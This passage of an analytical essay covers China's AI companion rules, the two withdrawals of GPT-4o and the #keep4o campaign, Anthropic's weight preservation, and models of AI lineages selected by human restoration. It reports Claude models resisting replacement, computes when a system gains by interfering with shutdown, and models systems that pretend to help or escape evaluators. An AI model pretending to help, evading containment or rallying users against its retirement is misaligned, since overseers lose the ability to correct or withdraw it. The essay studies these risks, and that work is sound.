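China's Interim Measures, in force since 15 July 2026, come closest to regulating attachment itself. They apply to services for the public that imitate a person's character and communication style and provide continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights and interests. Providers must also stop the service when a user asks to leave, without trying to prolong the conversation, which rules out the emotional appeals to stay that companion apps use when users say goodbye.

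These provisions would cover an AI that begged its users for money, whatever its reason, because the provider is responsible for the service. They might not cover a plea that cost the user nothing, and the same may be true in the EU. The rules also exclude work assistants that don't provide continuing emotional interaction, and Latham & Watkins think they probably exclude services for internal use. They would therefore not cover an assistant that tried to persuade an engineer at an AI company, although an engineer would be the most useful supporter for a strategic system.

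Which cases of attachment Article 8 covers depends on its exact wording. In the complete Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), it prohibits excessive catering to users that induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real-life relationships. On that reading, a service breaks the rule only if it does both. Just Security treats dependence and damaged relationships as alternatives, which would cover far more people, including someone who is emotionally dependent on a chatbot but still sees friends every weekend.

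Article 10 forbids providers from making dependence a goal of the service. A company that never had that goal could comply and still end up with dependent users. Article 18 partly covers such cases by requiring a provider that notices signs of excessive dependence to warn the user, however the dependence arose. But the warning is a reminder that the content comes from an AI, which most attached users already know. All users also get a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use.

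Providers must assess the safety of a service before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Just Security notes that the assessment includes how long people use the service but doesn't score emotional dependence separately. A regulator could therefore receive a complete report without learning how users would react if the service ended.

The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone's life or health has been harmed. Regulators can also order a service to stop, which is far more serious, but the rules had a large effect before anyone needed to use that power. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, the country's two most popular AI apps, shut down their user-built personas around the day the rules took effect. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026 and Qwen about 166 million, though not all of them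 used the personas. Some users mourned personas modelled on dead relatives or partners, and others were angry at losing a companion they had come to see as a lover over two years of daily conversation.

That was quick but crude. ByteDance redirected Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its own companion app, and smaller persona apps stayed open. The companies also left their general-purpose assistants alone, though GPT-4o, another general-purpose assistant, attracted one of the largest campaigns to save a model.

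### Banning the behaviour or banning the incentive

Rules against solicitation are easier to write, because they can describe what a system must not do. A law could forbid chatbots from asking users to oppose their retirement, and a regulator could check a complaint against the transcript. The laws above don't contain that rule, and they leave out the most worrying targets, but both gaps would be fairly easy to fix. But a ban on all such requests would also stop honest ones, and people who think an AI system may have interests of its own would have reason to object.

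A law can restrict the design choices that produce attachment, though it can't usefully forbid users to become attached. Hiniker and colleagues propose prohibiting companies from optimising for engagement, and allowing them to design for attachment only when it serves one of the user's specific goals. A regulator could then examine which metrics a company used to train its models and to choose between versions, without having to prove that anyone wanted users to become dependent or that a particular user had suffered.

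The main objection to a ban on measuring engagement is that engagement also reflects usefulness, so companies could lose reliable information about quality. Some adults also want a companion they will miss. In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, the media scholar Xin Yanyan (2026) sees the basic difference between the two countries as being that American law leaves the form of artificial intimacy to the user, except in emergencies such as suicide, while Chinese rules treat the user as vulnerable. A narrower rule might let companies keep measuring return visits but require them also to test for separation distress and report the results before making a warmer version the default.

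Rules about what companies may reward would miss personas that users copy from one another, since there may be no company whose incentives a regulator could change. For models that companies release and control, though, such rules would probably be easier to enforce than a ban on solicitation that required proof of the system's intent. A regulator can inspect a company's training targets and test results but has no comparable way to inspect what a model is trying to achieve. The usual claim about prohibition is therefore partly wrong for these models, even though a request is easier to forbid than a feeling.

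## When support stops people from withdrawing a system

Persuasion and attachment reduce human control only when somebody decides to withdraw a system but can't. OpenAI has twice decided to withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users got the first decision reversed within days but failed to change the second.

### The two retirements of GPT-4o

On Thursday 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and, without warning, stopped offering most users GPT-4o and other older models. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that complaints filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum almost immediately. In one post with 10,000 upvotes, a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. That Sunday, Sam Altman said the model would return and wrote that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on for their work had been a mistake. Paying users could choose GPT-4o again, and OpenAI would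 watch how many did so before deciding how long to keep it.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o for a second time. It explained that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day (OpenAI, 2026). That could be about 100,000 people, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Supporters sent thousands of messages to the live chat of an interview with Altman, and #keep4o campaigners threatened to cancel their subscriptions en masse. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, as planned.

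Supporters dispute the 0.1 per cent figure. #keep4o argues that OpenAI calculated it from some 800 million users, most of whom paid nothing and couldn't select GPT-4o. In that case, 0.1 per cent would be 800,000 people. If one user in 20 paid, those 800,000 would be 2 per cent of the users who could select GPT-4o. According to the petition *Save GPT-4o*, ChatGPT also kept switching people to versions of GPT-5, so they had to switch back by hand. These objections are fair, but even 2 per cent would be a small minority of paying users.

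### What the protesters objected to

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the first protest through 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent expressed dependence on it for work. These figures include the 6 per cent that expressed both.

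Lai also searched the posts for coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed". Of the posts that used them, 51.6 per cent made claims about users' rights, compared with 14.9 per cent of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Language about friendship and grief was no more common in the posts with coercive words. Lai concludes that taking away people's choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest.

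The evidence for this is thin. Only 31 posts used the coercive words, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 68 per cent. Another 41 posts explicitly complained about losing a choice but didn't use those words, and they mentioned rights no more often than the rest. The 1,482 posts came from just 381 accounts. #keep4o cites the study as proof that the uprising was mathematically predictable, but Lai reports only associations.

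A more useful idea in the study is *platform-bound companionship*. Many users believed that their companion existed only in GPT-4o. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Someone who believes this can't take the companion to another company, so the only way to keep it is to pressure OpenAI. Lai therefore suggests that companies offer archives, continued access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. These measures would probably make a particular model easier to retire, but they would also help the personality that people were attached to survive in other models.

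### What was different the second time

By February 2026 most people had been using newer models for six months, and those who still used GPT-4o had to select it. They also had two weeks to prepare for its withdrawal, although #keep4o supporters considered this a breach of Altman's promise of plenty of notice.

OpenAI had also tried to replace what people missed about GPT-4o. The company said in its announcement that feedback from GPT-4o's users shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. Many supporters found the new models colder, but OpenAI was deliberately copying a trait that had made people fight for the old one. So OpenAI may have managed to retire GPT-4o partly because it had given other models a similar manner.

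The lawsuits over alleged harms had also made it riskier to keep GPT-4o. Tech Justice Law Project, which published *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026), had lawyers who were suing the company. OpenAI didn't mention the lawsuits in its announcement, so we can't tell how much they influenced its decision to retire the model.

User attachment doesn't always work against the people who want to withdraw a system. According to #keep4o, OpenAI instructed GPT-4o to "frame the transition to a newer model as positive, safe, and beneficial". If that is accurate, users heard the case for retirement from the chatbot they wanted to save. An attached user may trust such a message more than a company's blog post.

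The protest in August 2025 delayed the retirement by about six months. I would not call that a loss of control, because OpenAI had presented the change as an upgrade, and Altman came to agree that making it so suddenly was a mistake. But we can learn little from this case about what would happen if a company wanted to withdraw a popular model because it was dangerous. A six-month delay could then do serious harm. Platformer recommends several months' notice before a retirement, but makes an exception for models that risk catastrophic harm.

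### What the movement has done since

量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, describes how the campaign continued after February. On 28 February more than 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco with hundreds of paper cranes. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to release the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least to promise not to delete them. By 11 October the main petition had 23,930 signatures, and OpenAI still hadn't responded to the campaign.

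The demand that OpenAI release GPT-4o's weights matters most for human control, because OpenAI couldn't take back the copies once people had them. This demand has much less support than the one to bring GPT-4o back to ChatGPT. *Save GPT-4o*, which asks for the weights, had 472 signatures in October.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users tried to manage without OpenAI's agreement by building their own versions through the API, which lets outside software use OpenAI's models. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date GPT-4o leaves the API, more than 17 months after OpenAI first withdrew it from ChatGPT. However, the article is a warning to website owners whose software may depend on a smaller version of the model, so ordinary business customers may have done more than the model's fans to keep it running.

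Another petition, *Open Source GPT-4o*, promises guides to continuing GPT-4o's persona on other models that people can run themselves. It also asks supporters to file complaints under US disability law, on the grounds that GPT-4o was an assistive technology. If a court or regulator ordered OpenAI to keep the model available, the company would lose the power to withdraw it, which petitions have not taken away.

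### Anthropic's retired models

Anthropic promised in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of any model it uses heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model it retires and record any preferences the model expresses, but it did not commit to acting on them. People can't use a model whose weights are only in storage, but the company can bring it back.

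Anthropic gives four reasons. Some users are attached to particular models even when newer ones are more capable. In tests, some Claude models showed an aversion to shutdown, misbehaving when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. The company also wants to study old models and, most speculatively, thinks retirement might affect their welfare.

Preservation could reduce a model's incentive to resist. If we put numbers on Elliott Thornley's argument about shutdown, interfering is worth

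(*g* − *f*) × (*U* − *P*)

which is the reduction in the chance of shutdown multiplied by how much the system prefers running (*U*) to being shut down (*P*). Suppose interfering cuts the chance from 90 to 70 per cent, *U* is 10 and *P* is 0. Interfering is then worth 2. If the promise of preservation raises *P* to 6, it is worth only 0.8, and a system that expects interference to cost it 1 will leave the decision alone. This works only if the system values being preserved and believes the promise.

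Anthropic later went further for Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company chose this model partly because it is interesting to study and partly because it is "beloved by many users". In its retirement interview, the model said it was at peace with retiring but hoped its "spark" would endure in some form. It also wanted to share its thoughts outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog, and its staff review and post the model's essays.

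Anthropic had asked the model for its preferences, and there is no sign that the model kept pressing for them, so this was not strategic solicitation as defined here. The company seems to have made a considered choice rather than lost control. It can still retrain, restrict and retire its models, and Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 for retirement in January 2027. Anthropic hasn't promised continued access to every old model, because the cost rises with each one it runs. It would have lost control if it concluded that a model's weights were too dangerous to keep, but kept them because users or staff wouldn't accept their deletion.

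Claude Opus 3 is nevertheless a small case of attachment-based selection, because people's affection helped it keep running after retirement while other models went into storage. Affection wasn't the only reason. Anthropic also considered Opus 3 its most aligned model when it came out. A commenter on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* suggests restarting old models from time to time to satisfy their wish for self-preservation. If companies did that only for models that expressed such a wish, they would be rewarding models for expressing it.

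### Why it matters which systems people restore

Lo and Zhao examine the consequences of such choices in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. In their model, helping people slows a lineage's growth in normal times but can help it recover from a shock, such as a hardware failure or a coordinated shutdown. People may favour helpful instances when they restore the lineage.

The main quantities are:

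- *p*, the chance of a shock in each generation;
- *c*, the share of its resources that an instance gives up by helping;
- *s*, the accuracy of human restoration, meaning that people restore a helpful instance with probability *s* and a self-serving one with probability 1 − *s*;
- *r*, the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what people can provide.

If people give no rewards in normal times, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is one in which the share of helpful instances is

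*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s* + *r*) / (2*s* − 1)

or zero if the result is negative. (The share can't exceed 1.) The first term is the value of the insurance. The second grows when people restore self-serving instances by mistake, or when the lineage can recover without them.

Take a 2 per cent chance of a shock and a 10 per cent cost of helping. With perfect human accuracy and no self-restoration, selection favours a lineage in which 20 per cent of instances help. At 95 per cent accuracy the share drops to about 15 per cent, and at 90 per cent accuracy to about 8 per cent. It reaches zero when accuracy falls to

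((1 − *p*)*c* + *p*) / ((1 − *p*)*c* + 2*p*) ≈ 85.5 per cent

That is the minimum for a lineage that can't restore itself at all. There is also a maximum for self-restoration. Even with perfect human accuracy, helping stops paying once *r* reaches

*p* / ((1 − *p*)*c*) ≈ 0.20

So a lineage needs to be only about a fifth as able to restore itself as people are to restore it before their gratitude no longer matters. Lo and Zhao also consider lineages that can invest in restoring themselves. Once this investment protects them more than helping people does, selection favours lineages that stop helping entirely over those that gradually help less.

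People may also not keep judging accurately enough whether a system deserves to be restored, because checking takes effort and everybody shares the benefits of helpful AI. In the model, if people who check get no extra benefit, they lose out to those who don't. Lo and Zhao say their thresholds are theoretical conditions, not forecasts, and nobody has good estimates of the quantities involved.

They don't model users' attachment or deliberate persuasion, but we can infer that both would lower *s*. Suppose people normally make the right decision 95 per cent of the time, but only half the time when affection unrelated to the system's helpfulness decides the case. Accuracy then falls below the minimum once affection decides about 21 per cent of cases. A persuasive system that reverses people's decisions would need to reverse only about 11 per cent of them to have the same effect. Persuasion lowers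 accuracy about twice as much per decision affected, but attachment could easily affect more decisions.

People must sometimes grow fond of systems because those systems help them, in which case affection might improve accuracy. But in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people missed the warmer models more without finding them significantly more helpful. OpenAI also had mixed motives for restoring GPT-4o, since users had told the company both that they needed time to adapt their work and that they preferred the model's warmth.

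### Why harsher penalties can backfire

People could instead deny computing power to systems that they judge to be self-serving. Lo and Zhao compare four kinds of system under such a penalty: those that serve themselves openly, those that really help, those that only pretend to help, and those that escape to computers that the evaluators don't control. In their example, helping reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, pretending by 15 per cent and escaping by 20 per cent. Evaluators misjudge openly self-serving systems and really helpful ones 10 per cent of the time, but never catch those that pretend or escape.

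The table gives each system's growth factor, where 1 is that of a self-serving system with no penalty.

| Growth lost when judged self-serving | Serves itself openly | Really helps | Pretends to help | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

A system does best by helping only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Below that range, it does better by openly serving itself. Above that range, it does better by pretending to help, because evaluators' mistakes hurt helpful systems badly and a successful pretender never incurs the penalty.

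Better evaluation solves this problem, but tougher penalties don't. If we halve the error rate to 5 per cent, a system does better by helping than by pretending, even when the penalty is 100 per cent. But a likeable system may find it easier to seem helpful. If charm reduced the effort of pretending from 15 to 12 per cent, with the error rate still at 10 per cent, the highest penalty that favours real help would fall from 56 to 22 per cent.

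### Whether imperfect containment breeds evasion

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar argument about containment. They warn that any control over evolving AI that isn't completely effective will select for the ability to get around it, much as widespread antibiotic use promotes resistance.

Suppose one copy of a system in 1,000 is good at hiding. Each purge removes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of those that are good at hiding. After two purges, about 71 per cent of the surviving copies are good at hiding. The purges have still removed more than 99.9 per cent of all copies, so they have worked well unless the survivors can multiply. If they can, the next population will be much harder to remove.

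Boudry accepts that it would probably be very hard to eliminate AI systems that reproduce without human supervision, but doubts that this would end in catastrophe. Some computer viruses change their own code to avoid detection, yet defenders update their software long before a virus infects every computer. This arms race has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic result. Boudry expects well-behaved AI systems to help hunt down rogue ones, and thinks that only extremely rapid self-improvement could let a rogue system win permanently.

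The comparison with computer viruses is reassuring about catastrophe, but it doesn't show that people could withdraw a particular system completely. It also leaves out supporters. People whose computers have a virus want to get rid of it and rarely try to reinstall it, whereas people who are fond of a persona save it in files and move it to another company's model.

Containment works best when one company holds every copy. OpenAI could remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for everyone on the same day, so no hidden copies remained there to multiply. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's argument applies much more to open-weight models and to personas that spread as text. A company can also select for subtler behavior by correcting only the behavior people notice. OpenAI may have done this when it reversed the April 2025 update, by leaving in place a model that flattered users more mildly.

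### How each kind of support fails

A secret campaign for support can collapse as soon as one person reports it. The copies of a model share the same weights, so a developer that finds the behaviour in one conversation can retrain or withdraw all of them. The developer can also warn its staff and check whom else the system approached. Exposure won't undo everything, because an engineer may already have copied the weights. Exposure also has less effect on an open appeal. UFAIR itself published Maya's plea, and people who sympathised with it had no deception to discover.

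Attachment doesn't depend on secrecy, so exposure does little to end it. Someone may know that a company trained a chatbot to be warm and still miss it. When a company retires one popular model, people can become attached to another. About 200 people attended a funeral for Claude 3 in San Francisco on 2 August 2025, days before the first protest over GPT-4o. *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on Google's developer forum, uses the #keep4o campaign's arguments to ask Google to keep Gemini 2.5 Pro. In November 2026 ChatGPT users started a petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), against the retirement of an older voice feature the following month.

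Each of these campaigns is much weaker than a successful plot among a company's engineers would be. Many participants also have practical reasons to object, such as needing the system for work or accessibility. But weak pressure can matter if it recurs. If supporters had a 5 per cent chance of blocking any one retirement, they would have a 64 per cent chance of blocking at least one of 20.

Developers also have a reason to let that pressure return, because the easiest way to calm users of a retired model is to make the next one just as likeable.
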